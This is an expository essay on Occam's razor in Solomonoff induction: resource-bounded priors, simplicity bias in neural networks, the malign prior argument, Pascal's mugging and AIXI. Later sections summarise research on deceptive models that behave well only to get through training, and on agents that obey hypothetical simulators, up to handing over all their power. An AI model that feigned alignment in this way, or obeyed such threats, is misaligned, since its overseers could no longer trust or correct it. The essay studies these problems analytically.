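Yudkowsky argues that Occam's razor, as the universal prior formalises it, measures the length of a program's code, not the memory or time the program uses. A billion extra galaxies that obey the same equations therefore add nothing to the code, but a rule that deletes photons when nobody can observe them makes it longer because the rule is an additional law. He makes an exception for models whose predictions depend on the exact starting position of every particle, since those positions count towards the model's length.

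A penalty on running time can reverse this. Suppose "Full" is the 1,000-bit program that computes our entire universe in 10^120 steps. "Patchwork" has the same laws plus 150 bits of rules for skipping or simplifying whatever makes no difference to one observer's data, and it takes 10^50 steps. Both programs print the same bits. The table gives their penalties in bits.

| Prior | Full | Patchwork | Result |
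|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 1,000 | 1,150 | Full leads by 150 |
| S_Kt | 1,399 | 1,316 | Patchwork leads by 83 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 2,399 | 2,466 | Full leads by 67 |
| Universal prior with T = 10^100 | Excluded | 1,150 | Only Patchwork remains |

Under S_Kt, Patchwork leads as long as its extra rules take fewer than about 232 bits. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the limit is about 116 bits.

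It is uncertain how many bits the rules would take, but some ways of saving computation need hardly any. One is lazy evaluation, a technique in which a program starts from the required result and computes only the steps that contribute to it. Every program must already have a rule for reading an observer's data out of its world, so a program could work backwards from that data and never compute the departed photon. It would not need a law about photons or a definition of an observer.

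But exact lazy evaluation can omit only events that never affect the data, and most of the matter in our visible past affects us slightly through its light or gravity. Reducing the computation by a factor as large as 10^70 requires rough approximations of places that nobody examines closely. The program then needs rules for how much precision to use and where, and a new telescope could expose a mistake, so the 150 bits in the example may be far too few.

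The two hypotheses always predict the same data for the observer, but they can differ on something the observer cares about. Yudkowsky imagines launching a spaceship to found a colony so distant that no message could ever return. In Full, people live there, while in Patchwork, the program stops computing the ship once it can no longer affect us. With an 83-bit lead for Patchwork, Anna would put the odds against the colony's existence at 2^83 to 1 and see no point in the launch.

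Ben can use Patchwork for his forecasts and still launch the ship. Yudkowsky distinguishes between belief in the "implied invisible", which follows from laws we have tested, and the "additional invisible", which needs a separate assumption. Our confidence is in the laws, and they imply that the photon and the colonists continue to exist. If Ben skips calculating part of the world because the result won't affect his data, he learns nothing about whether that part exists.

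Yudkowsky adds that reality has repeatedly turned out to be bigger than people thought, so a razor that penalised size would have been wrong each time. This is strong evidence against a heavy penalty, but weaker evidence against S_Kt, which penalises a thousandfold increase in computation by only ten bits. One commenter on the essay likewise allows for a very small penalty on memory, which would rarely matter but might affect the choice between interpretations of quantum mechanics.

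### A world without chance or large quantum computers

Schmidhuber accepts that the limit is a belief and draws conclusions about physics from it. He adopts the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse's thesis that some machine computes the universe deterministically. From this and the speed prior, he predicts that apparent randomness comes from a fast pseudo-random generator, that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", and that algorithms depending on truly random inputs from their environment will not scale well.

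The generator might, for example, determine when each neutron decays. Schmidhuber also expects hidden regularities in experiments on entangled particles, whose measured properties remain correlated over long distances. He says such a regularity would be nonlocal, so researchers would have to look for it across separated measurements.

Schmidhuber's confidence in a hidden generator depends heavily on how his prior penalizes length. There are 2^n sequences of n bits, and for most of them the best program is little more than an instruction to copy the bits that follow it. Under S_Kt, each copying program has a weight of about 2^−n / n, so together they have about 1/n. Under Schmidhuber's prior, each has about 2^−2n / n, so together they have about 2^−n / n. For a record of a million bits, S_Kt gives patternless data a probability of roughly one in a million, up to a constant factor, while Schmidhuber's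 prior practically rules it out. Filan and colleagues showed that S_Kt can also learn probabilistic sources, so penalizing running time does not by itself require anyone to believe in a hidden generator.

The prediction is hard to test. Schmidhuber admits that finding the generator would verify it but that no search of fixed length could refute it. The binary digits of π look random, although a very short program prints them. Missing data also make patterns harder to see, just as it is much harder to recognize counting from 7, 19, 54, 57 than from the complete list of 1 to 100. If cryptographers are right that good pseudo-random generators exist, physicists could test decay times for centuries and find no pattern. He suggests that evidence may be lacking mainly because so few people have looked.

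Quantum computing offers a better test, though a harder one than it first appears. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, takes up to 2^n numbers to describe, and an ordinary program that tracks them all needs at least that many steps. But S_Kt penalizes the logarithm of the total running time, and a world like Full already takes 10^120 steps, or about 2^399. Adding a perfect 300-qubit machine would require about 2^300 more steps, which would barely change the total. With 1,000 qubits, the penalty would rise from 399 bits to 1,000. By this estimate, the speed prior gives a reason to expect quantum computers to fail only above about 400 nearly perfect qubits.

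Quantum processors with a few dozen qubits work, but ordinary computers can simulate machines of that size, so these processors are only weak evidence against Schmidhuber's prediction. A chip with many more qubits tests the prediction only if its errors are rare enough that no fast classical approximation reproduces its output. In the lecture he narrows the claim, saying that adiabatic machines and others that simulate quantum systems may work nicely. He expects universal machines of the kind that could break cryptographic codes to fail. If such a machine factored numbers far beyond the reach of known classical methods, that would be strong evidence against a world that a classical computer could simulate quickly. It would not be conclusive, because nobody has proved that there is no fast classical method of factoring.

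Ben should not make that prediction. If his class excludes every program that can represent a large quantum computer, his posterior will favour worlds in which the machine fails, whatever physicists have learned. For anyone who limits resources for practical reasons, it seems better to admit quantum circuits to the class, as *Efficient Induction* suggests, because quantum theory has much more evidence behind it than the assumption that the world takes little computation to simulate.

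### Whether evidence removes the differences between limits

Enough data might make the choice of resource limit unimportant. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins supports the corresponding claim for unbounded universal priors. If two priors agree on which events have probability zero, each assigns probability 1 to their forecasts converging as both are updated on the same data. Any two universal priors meet this condition, because each gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the probability that the other gives it.

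Neth argues that anyone who uses a computable approximation cannot rely on this defence. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence. Another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability, and then the condition of the theorem fails. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to an event and the other gives it zero, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which more shared evidence moves the two towards maximal disagreement.

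For example, suppose one predictor contains only Coin, and another divides its weight equally between Coin and Zeros. Putnam's construction applied to the first gives an endless run of 0s. After twenty 0s, the first predictor still gives the next 0 a probability of 50%, while the second gives it 99.99995%. The probability that the next thousand bits are all 0s is practically zero under the first and almost 1 under the second. Further 0s widen the gap. Two time limits can produce the same result if one admits the program for the true process and the other excludes it.

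People who want the universal prior to be both objective and useful face a dilemma. They can appeal to convergence to answer the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary machine, but only the uncomputable version guarantees convergence, so they lose that answer if they switch to approximations that can be computed. They could require all approximations to agree on what is impossible, but then all of them would rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

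Neth doubts that a physical agent's real probabilities can be those of the uncomputable prior, with the approximations serving only as calculating tools, because whatever the agent represents and acts on is presumably computable. Sterkenburg adds that calling a predictor an approximation to the universal prior means little, since for any computable predictor one can choose a universal machine and finite limits that make it count as one.

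The best reply is to concede that agreement isn't guaranteed but defend accuracy. A cautious user can average several approximations. An equal mixture of 1,000 computable predictors is also computable, and by the general error bound it loses at most ten bits more than the best of them. Evidence can also settle many of the disputes that Neth describes. In the example with the run of 0s, the predictor that contains only Coin loses one more bit with every observation. Anyone who gave both predictors some initial weight will soon favor the other one, so the disagreement lasts only for someone who gave the better hypothesis no weight.

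This reply does not restore a universal prior. The mixture has a Putnam sequence of its own, and if all 1,000 predictors share a time limit that excludes the true process, averaging them doesn't help. Neth notes that this need not trouble subjective Bayesians, who regard a prior as an expression of personal assumptions, because they never expected evidence to produce agreement among people who share no assumptions about the world.

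Full and Patchwork print the same data, so convergence would not have helped with them anyway. Two people using unbounded universal priors on different machines could agree about every future observation and still disagree by a factor of 2^100 or more about whether the distant colonists exist.

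## Whether trained neural networks weight hypotheses this way

Most predictors in practical use are neural networks, functions with many parameters that training adjusts to fit data. A network doesn't enumerate programs or assign weights to hypotheses, but it has something like a prior, because many parameter settings compute the same function. If we choose the parameters at random, the chance of getting a particular function is the share of settings that compute it, just as the chance of drawing a hypothesis at random from all N-bit strings is the share of strings that express it. A function that depends on only a few parameters has a large share because the other parameters can take any value, like the padding after a short program.

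### The error bound for networks

Bushnaq uses this analogy to extend his bound for cut-off induction to Bayesian learning on neural networks. The inductor starts with a uniform distribution over a finite region of parameter space, updates it by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all the parameter settings. Because parameters are real numbers, specifying one setting exactly could take infinitely many bits. Bushnaq therefore counts every setting whose log-probabilities match those of a good predictor g to within ε bits on every possible input.

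Let v(ε) be the share of parameter space that these settings occupy. Each of them gives every label at least 2^−ε times the probability that g gives it, so after n labels the mixture satisfies

m(y) ≥ v(ε) × 2^−nε × g(y).

Taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/m(y)) ≤ log₂(1/g(y)) + log₂(1/v(ε)) + nε.

The term log₂(1/v(ε)) replaces the program's length, and nε is the extra loss the tolerance allows. The bound holds for every ε, so we can choose the value that makes it lowest. Suppose g depends on 100 parameters, and each must lie within a fraction ε of its range. The table gives the upper bound on excess loss, in bits.

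| Tolerance ε | Bits to locate g | Ceiling after 10,000 labels | Ceiling after 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 332 | 1,332 | 100,332 |
| 0.01 | 664 | 764 | 10,664 |
| 0.001 | 997 | 1,007 | 1,997 |
| 0.0001 | 1,329 | 1,330 | 1,429 |

The network could have a million other parameters without changing these figures, provided they never affected the output.

Singular learning theory, an established theory of Bayesian learning on networks, requires a close match only on average over the source of the training data. Bushnaq requires a close match on every input so that the bound still holds when the source changes. This stricter requirement makes v(ε) smaller, and he leaves open how much smaller it is in practice.

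### Two conjectures about networks and programs

Bushnaq then asks whether replacing programs with networks is like switching to another programming language. He first conjectures that an inductor that uses programs can match any network to within about the number of bits needed to locate the network's parameters and describe its architecture. He thinks something like this is true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network.

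The second conjecture is the reverse, that an inductor using networks would match any program within the limits, apart from an extra loss equal to the program's length plus the bits needed to set up a bounded universal machine inside the network. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false in general, because many architectures can't simulate such a machine. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials resembles one over programs.

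The second conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a bounded machine, such as transformers (the architecture behind most language models) that write out intermediate steps and read them back. Bushnaq found even this hard to prove, because the unused parameters tend to interfere with the simulation unless they have particular values. His attempts kept producing a constant factor in front of the program's length. If that factor were two, a program of L bits would have a weight of about 4^−L, the same steep penalty as in Schmidhuber's speed prior.

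The malign prior argument applies to networks only if something like the second conjecture is true. Without it, a short program has no guaranteed share of parameter space, whether it is for a strange world or a good predictor. The theory therefore also gives less assurance that networks will predict well.

### Experiments on simplicity bias

Researchers can see which functions an architecture favours by sampling its parameters at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* for Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer to each combination of yes-or-no inputs. They estimated a function's complexity from how much a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which exploits repeated passages, could shorten its list of answers. Sterkenburg reports that the probability of random parameters producing a given function fell roughly as 2 to the power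 of minus its complexity, and that the choice of sampling distribution made little difference.

This rate of decline offsets the growth in the number of functions, so every level of complexity has about the same total weight. Mingard and colleagues also varied the architecture to change the strength of the bias. They combined the resulting prior with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions networks learned through ordinary training.

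The result shows a preference for simplicity, but not necessarily for short programs. For example, a short program can generate the binary digits of π, but a Lempel–Ziv compressor doesn't detect it. The malign prior argument requires that a function gain weight when a short but very slow program computes it, and we can't determine from this experiment whether that happens.

Theoretical work on the size of a network's weights bears more directly on this question. Many training methods favour small weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that this is already a strong preference for functions with short programs. It also cites a result by Jacot that connects weight size with the size of a logical circuit. Program length and circuit size could differ enormously for World, which is a short program but might need a vast circuit. Which measure applies presumably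 depends on whether the network can reuse the same weights for as many steps as it needs.

Random sampling describes the prior, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss and stops at one setting. The Bayesian picture describes training well only if this setting resembles a random draw from all the settings that fit the data. Earlier experiments on this gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew random networks until one fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that networks chosen this way generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much more data and found that, in many models, most of the well-fitting settings generalised about as well as trained networks, or better.

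In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested whether the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings. An algorithm flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. From the amount of steering needed to visit all combinations equally often, they estimated how many settings produced each one. With training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This supports the Bayesian picture, though the networks and training sets were tiny by current standards.

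### Networks trained on the output of random programs

A network can also acquire a prior from its training data. Suppose each training sequence comes from a program chosen at random, and the network is trained to minimize its average loss in predicting the next symbol. To predict well, it has to infer from the beginning of a sequence which programs might have produced it. With perfect training, its predictions would match the Bayesian mixture over those programs, even though its parameters stay fixed after training.

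Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with programs written in a simple universal language of seven instructions. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences (500,000 rounds of 128).

Nobody can compute the exact universal prior, so the networks were compared with a loose upper bound on its loss, derived from shortened versions of the programs that generated the test sequences. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, and larger networks generally did better than smaller ones. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory. Some of what the networks learned transferred to other algorithmic tasks, but it improved accuracy only slightly.

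Grau-Moya and colleagues had an exact standard for a simpler source, in which each symbol depends on a variable number of previous symbols. A known algorithm computes the Bayesian mixture for this source, and large transformers matched the algorithm almost perfectly on sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of the ideal predictor.

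These networks learned to mix over programs under a hard time limit, so no program in their training data could have simulated a world. Even within that limit, a good average score is little evidence of accuracy in rare cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a network whose expected total loss, over sequences drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the ideal. They prove that its average excess squared error is at most of order η, but that the excess for a source with prior weight w can be of order η/w.

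Their proof changes the predictor only after a beginning that is very improbable under the mixture. If that beginning has a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion, replacing the next million predictions with coin flips adds only about 0.001 bits to the average loss. But on a predictable source that always starts this way, the network can only guess for those million predictions, while the ideal predictor's total squared error would be at most about 20 if the source had a weight of 2^−30.

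Therefore, neither the error bound nor the calculations about strange hypotheses can be applied to a trained network in rare situations. Its forecast there may reflect a simulating world, an ordinary predictor or an accident of training, and the average loss doesn't show which. Li and Teng suggest including more examples of important but rare cases. If such cases make up 1% of the training data, the factor multiplying η is about 100 instead of a billion. This remedy requires knowing in advance which cases to include.

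### What the comparison explains

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in their input could be seen as a sign that they roughly approximate the universal prior. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. By Sterkenburg's argument about approximations, the dispute has little content until someone specifies the machine and the limits.

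Sterkenburg makes a similar objection to Mingard and colleagues' conclusions. He accepts that the bias they found is interesting and may help explain why networks generalise. But he argues that every predictor favours data that are short in some code, so a match with one popular compressor identifies a particular assumption about the world, not a universal preference for simplicity. No actual network shares the universal prior's reliability on all computable data, and the comparison doesn't explain why real data suit networks. He sees identifying the bias as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits.

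The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect Bushnaq's bound, which doesn't depend on universality. The bound requires only that some good predictor occupy a reasonable share of parameter space, and whether one does depends on the particular architecture and task.

### Penalising computation during training

If a network's bias favours the wrong hypothesis, trainers could try to change the bias. Christiano, Xu and Ajeya Cotra considered this in a report on how to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. Suppose trainers train a system on questions whose answers people have checked. It might learn to be a "direct translator", which looks up the answer in its own model of the world, or a "human imitator", which works out what a person would say. Both give the same answers wherever people are right, so the training data may not distinguish them. They suggested penalising computation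 time, because imitating a person requires reproducing a lot of human reasoning, while looking up an answer may take much less computation.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that this would be enough. The translator has to search the system's own model, which in a very capable system would be larger than a human's. It has an advantage only if human reasoning is too hard to reproduce perfectly during training, so that the translator gets better answers for the same computation. The translator may also take many more bits to describe. If it is 300 bits longer and 1,000 times faster, the speed prior S_Kt offsets only about ten of those bits, leaving it about 290 behind. A much heavier penalty on running time would favour a table of memorised answers over both.

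Hubinger examines a similar argument about deception. A model that has its own goals and behaves well only to get through training must compute both how to do the task and why it should pretend, which takes extra time. But the model could store the second conclusion and look it up, which takes almost no time. A fast model might also search for methods internally, and the fastest search tends to find methods that are simple to describe rather than ones that run fast. This internal search could then bring back the simplicity bias that the speed penalty was meant to counteract.

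A penalty on computation can also damage generalisation. Hubinger imagines training a model on balls that bounce around a box and collide only with their neighbours. With 100 balls, a general rule checks all 4,950 pairs for collisions, but if each ball has six neighbours, a rule that checks only neighbouring pairs needs 300 checks. The penalty favours this shortcut, which works perfectly in training but fails once the balls mix. More varied training data would help, because the shortcut would then make mistakes that training could correct.

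He also cites double descent, in which test performance is worst when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, then improves as the network grows. If size measures computation, choosing the network that fits with the least computation would select the worst one. One commenter replied that these experiments usually vary a network's width, which hardly affects how long it takes to run. Hubinger notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so penalising depth alone may do little harm. He concludes that some bias towards speed probably improves safety but is unlikely to solve these problems alone, and that it might make systems less capable.

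### Hypotheses that agree on all the training data

The translator and the imitator are a small example of the problem of a strange hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly so far. To know which one training will favour, we need to know their relative weights among the parameter settings that fit all the data.

None of these experiments measures how much weight a trained network gives to a strange hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues sort networks by their accuracy on test images of the same kind as the training images, so a network that fails only on some rare signal would count among the best. The Boolean functions that Mingard and colleagues study can agree on the training data and differ elsewhere, but they are too simple to represent a world that contains simulators. Grau-Moya and colleagues measure the loss on whole sequences, not the weight given to each program behind the predictions.

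*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) comes closest to testing this. It estimates how much of the parameter space around a trained network produces nearly the same behaviour, and finds less around "poisoned" networks, which generalise badly, than around normal ones. This is mildly encouraging, but the strange hypotheses at issue would generalise well until the critical moment, so the result may not apply to them. The estimate also covers only the region around one setting of the parameters. Distant settings may compute the same function, just as many long programs can express one hypothesis, and their combined share of parameter space could be much larger.

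## What an agent should do with the weight that remains

A hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a billion can change a forecast by at most one part in a billion. If it is wrong about the next bit while the rest of the mixture is right, the predictor loses about 0.0000000014 bits. But an agent multiplies probabilities by stakes. If the same hypothesis predicts a loss of ten billion units unless the agent takes a precaution, the expected loss is ten units, which justifies giving up one unit to take the precaution.

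The standard model of such an agent is Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment, weights each one by the universal prior and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only relative to this prior. No other agent has a higher expected reward under the prior's weights, though other agents earn more in some environments. If the prior favours strange worlds, an agent that is optimal under it acts on that weighting.

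The error bound also weakens when the predictor becomes an agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007), AIXI guesses the bits of a computable sequence and receives a reward for each correct guess. Hutter proves that AIXI makes at most about 2^K errors, where K is the length of the shortest program for the sequence. The bound for a pure predictor is proportional to K. If K is 20, the bounds are about a million errors for AIXI and about twenty for the predictor, ignoring constant factors. Each error by the predictor rules out about half of the remaining programs, but the proof guarantees only that each error by AIXI rules out at least one. Hutter strongly suspects that a better bound exists, though he could not prove it.

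### Payoffs that outgrow their probabilities

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The number is written in Donald Knuth's up-arrow notation. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. Even with three arrows, one fewer than in the stranger's number, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below.

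His story is improbable, because a program for it has to describe an outer world and his powers over ours. Suppose this takes 10,000 bits, which gives the story a weight of about 10^−3010. That is small enough to dismiss a threat to 10^100 people. But dividing 3↑↑↑3 by 10^3010 leaves it practically unchanged, so an agent that strictly minimises expected deaths hands over the money.

A common reply is that the stranger is just as likely to kill the people because he did get the money, so the two possibilities cancel. A commenter on the essay answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky adds in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that the cancellation would have to be almost perfect. If the two probabilities differ by even 10^−5000, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 overrides everything else the agent cares about.

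*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that the problem affects every action whose result is uncertain, even if the agent never meets a stranger. The agent in the proof gives some weight to every computable hypothesis that fits its data, and each weight is at least the value of some computable function of the hypothesis's program. Its utility function, which measures how much it values each outcome, is computable and unbounded. Under these assumptions, the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

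The proof compares how fast the values of outcomes grow with how fast the weights of hypotheses shrink. If we number all programs, we can define B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before halting. B(n) exceeds any given computable function infinitely often, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. From the program that prints B(n), we can build a hypothesis that reproduces every observation so far and then gives the agent an outcome worth at least B(n) in absolute value. The minimum weight of this hypothesis shrinks only at a computable rate, so B(n) is infinitely often larger than one divided by the weight. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore each contribute at least one unit in absolute value to the sum, so it cannot converge.

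More evidence does not help, because the hypotheses in the proof are constructed to fit all the evidence. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot rank its policies. AIXI avoids this problem because its rewards come from a fixed range and it discounts the future or plans only to a fixed horizon. Forecasts avoid it too, because no hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1.

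### What each limit does to the sum

A length limit of N bits leaves finitely many programs, so the sum is finite if every payoff is finite. But the largest payoff that an N-bit program can produce grows much faster than 2^−N shrinks. Suppose each extra arrow adds three bits to a program. Going from 3↑↑3 to 3↑↑↑3 then divides the weight by eight and raises the payoff from 7.6 trillion to a power tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The agent's choice can depend almost entirely on the few programs just below the limit, and raising N by three bits may reverse that choice.

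A limit or charge on running time works better if payoffs take time to compute. Suppose no program can produce a payoff larger than c times its running time, perhaps because simulating a life takes at least a certain number of steps. With a hard limit of T steps, no payoff exceeds cT. Under S_Kt, the speed prior that divides each program's weight by its running time t, the contributions of all programs together are at most

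Σ [2^−|p| / t(p)] × c × t(p) = c × Σ 2^−|p| ≤ c.

The running time cancels, and the remaining weights add up to at most 1 in a prefix-free language. The time t(p) must include the steps that produce the payoff. If the agent counts only the steps that print the record so far, it does not penalize the program for the time needed to produce a promised future payoff.

This argument shows that the sum converges, but slow worlds can still matter to the decision. In the earlier example, Shortcut leads the slower program World by 49 bits under S_Kt. But if both produce payoffs in proportion to their running times, World's payoff is about 2^349 times larger, so World counts for about 2^300 times as much in the decision, the same as its lead under the universal prior. The time penalty lowers World's weight in the forecast, but the larger payoff restores its influence on the action. The ceiling of c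 also holds only before the agent conditions on evidence. Conditioning divides by the small total weight of the programs that fit the data, which raises the ceiling to about 2^350 × c in this example.

The argument fails if a program can name a payoff without computing it. A program can print a 1,000-digit binary number in about 1,000 steps, which adds only ten bits to its penalty, and the number can be as large as 10^301. Arrow notation can name even larger numbers in fewer steps. If the agent takes such a number at face value, the sum diverges again. De Blanc's agents are open to this because their utility depends only on what they perceive. He calls this assumption philosophically questionable and compares it to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family. An agent that cares about unseen people has a related problem, because a program like Patchwork, which computes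 only what affects the agent's data, never has to compute the stranger's victims, although its laws may imply that they exist.

| Prior | Payoff at most c per step | Payoff that a program can name |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | Can diverge | Can diverge |
| Length limit N | Finite, but outgrows every computable function of N | The same |
| Limits N and T | At most cT | Finite, but can be enormous |
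| S_Kt | At most c | Can diverge |

(The table gives sums before any evidence and assumes that each program's payoff is finite.)

A hard time limit also affects how an agent treats programs that stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider an environment with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each successive reward counts half as much as the one before. If the agent interprets the missing probability as death, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth 2/3. If it instead rescales the remaining probability to total 1, the second is worth 2, so the agent prefers it.

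If the missing probability comes from programs that have run out of steps, an agent that interprets it as death will avoid actions that make its world harder to compute, although the danger exists only in its own calculations. With negative rewards, it would seek out such actions, because death would end its losses. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They propose that the agent treat the missing probability as ignorance and consider every way of distributing it among possible continuations.

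In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky had already considered penalising hypotheses for their running time. He called this "a hack that solves the problem" and asked whether it was true. Anna, who believes that her world takes little computation, can answer yes. Ben limits running time only because his computer is slow, so if he used the penalty to solve the problem, he would be changing his beliefs because he disliked what they implied he should do. The online essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls this the wrong order, since we should form beliefs first and then decide how to act on them.

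### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty with an independent justification. If one decision settles the fate of N people, at most a few of them can be in a position to make it. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of about 1/N to being in that position. The stranger can then no longer strengthen the offer by naming more victims, because multiplying their number by a million also divides the probability by a million.

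This penalty applies only to hypotheses in which the agent has unusual influence over the universe. Unlike a penalty on running time, it doesn't count against a large universe, so the distant galaxies and the colonists keep their full weight. A hypothesis also can't avoid the penalty by naming a huge number without computing it. But a designer has to define what counts as affecting somebody. *Pascal's Muggle* suggests counting points in a network of causes and effects instead of people.

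Hanson's penalty has to be an extra assumption because it also applies to people whom a universal prior may barely penalize. A universal prior reduces a hypothesis's weight according to the number of bits needed to specify the observer's location. Picking one of N otherwise similar people takes about log₂ N bits, which reduces the weight by a factor of N. But a person in a unique position may have a very short description, such as "the one next to the button", so the reduction may be much smaller.

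For stakes within the known universe, evidence can overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes that the future might contain 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the hundred billion humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being one of those humans at roughly 10^−68. Overcoming a prior that low takes about 226 bits of evidence, far fewer than the million or so bits the eyes send the brain each second.

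For much larger stakes, the penalty prevents the agent from being persuaded by any evidence it could realistically gather. Suppose a physicist finds simple equations that fit all the observations of dark energy, and they imply that our descendants could create 10^(10^100) people. We could prevent those people from existing by destroying ourselves, so the penalty gives the equations a prior probability of about one in 10^(10^100). Raising that to even odds would take more than 10^100 bits of evidence, but a century of sensory data at a million bits per second contains only about 3 × 10^15. An agent with this prior must reject the equations, however well physicists confirm them.

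The agent's actions may still respond to evidence. Suppose the stranger promises to save X lives for five dollars and then opens a burning hole in the sky, which is a billion times more likely to happen if he is telling the truth. The probability that he is truthful rises from 1/X to about a billion divided by X, so paying him saves an expected billion lives. The agent pays, though it remains almost certain that the offer is false. Its willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence and not on X. This seems sensible, but Yudkowsky is uncomfortable with paying for an offer while being almost certain that it is false.

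The leverage penalty also needs a penalty on program length. A 1/X chance of saving X lives is worth one life in expectation, as is a 1/(X + 1) chance of saving X + 1 lives, and infinitely many such possibilities add up to an infinite expected value. Multiplying each term by 2^−|p| makes the sum converge for the same reason as with the 1/t penalty, except that the number of people cancels instead of the number of steps. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* similarly proposes a prior that falls in proportion to the payoff, to limit what an agent can lose.

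### Promises and threats from simulators

Simulators can pose the same problem as the stranger's offer without appearing to the agent. Suppose an agent gives probability s to being in a simulation whose owners reward obedience with R units, and obeying loses it C units if the world is real. Obeying has the higher expected value whenever s × R exceeds (1 − s) × C. If s is one in a billion and R is a trillion times C, the expected gain is about 1,000 times the expected loss, so an agent that maximizes expected value obeys. The malign prior argument therefore matters to such an agent even if simulators have far too little weight to affect its forecasts.

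Wyeth argued that the people who use the prior in the world called Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody intervenes there. An agent can speed this up by doing what the supposed simulators want. If it obeys and no reward comes, a hypothesis that gave the reward a probability of one half loses half its weight relative to ordinary physics. Twenty such failures reduce that relative weight by a factor of about a million.

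A reply below *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that a threat can last much longer, because the punishment may come only if the agent disobeys. As long as the agent obeys, the threatening hypothesis and ordinary physics both predict that nothing unusual will happen. The agent could therefore obey a thousand demands, giving something up each time, without changing the relative odds of the two hypotheses.

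The agent could test the threat by disobeying once. Suppose the threat has a one in a million chance of being real, the punishment is a loss of a billion units, and the agent loses one unit each time it obeys. The expected loss from the test is 1,000 units, so the test is worthwhile only if the agent expects more than about 1,000 further demands. If the punishment were a million times worse, the agent would have to expect more than a billion. An agent that reasons this way would therefore never test a large enough threat, and if the simulators postponed the punishment until after its last decision, no test would be possible.

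Promises are safer only if the agent can survive believing a false one. Another participant in the discussion imagines simulators who ask the agent to build a copy of them, hand over all its power and then wait for the reward. When the reward doesn't come, the agent learns that the promise was false but can no longer undo what it did.

### Whether a different decision theory helps

One commenter on Wyeth's essay argued that these are problems of decision theory more than of belief, because the agent's policy helps determine how likely it is to be in a simulation. In the commenter's view, simulators copy an agent's observations only if they expect to influence it. An agent that reliably refuses to be influenced gives them no reason to copy its observations, so it should conclude that it is probably not in their simulation.

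The critic replied that every decision theory needs a description of the situation, which it gets from the agent's beliefs. Nothing marks a malign hypothesis as malign. The agent's model of the world just starts to predict that most of its available actions will end in disaster. The agent cannot decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they are adversarial, since that would be another belief.

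The commenter's argument works against simulators who can predict the agent and who act only when they expect to succeed. If such simulators foresee that the agent will refuse, their program does not reproduce the agent's observations, and the simulation hypothesis loses weight. But a bounded agent also has to work this out, and its prior may contain simulators who predict it badly or threaten it anyway. Refusal also doesn't lower the weight of a hypothesis that falsely predicts disaster without involving simulators. In these cases, the critic seems right that the agent's beliefs are at fault.

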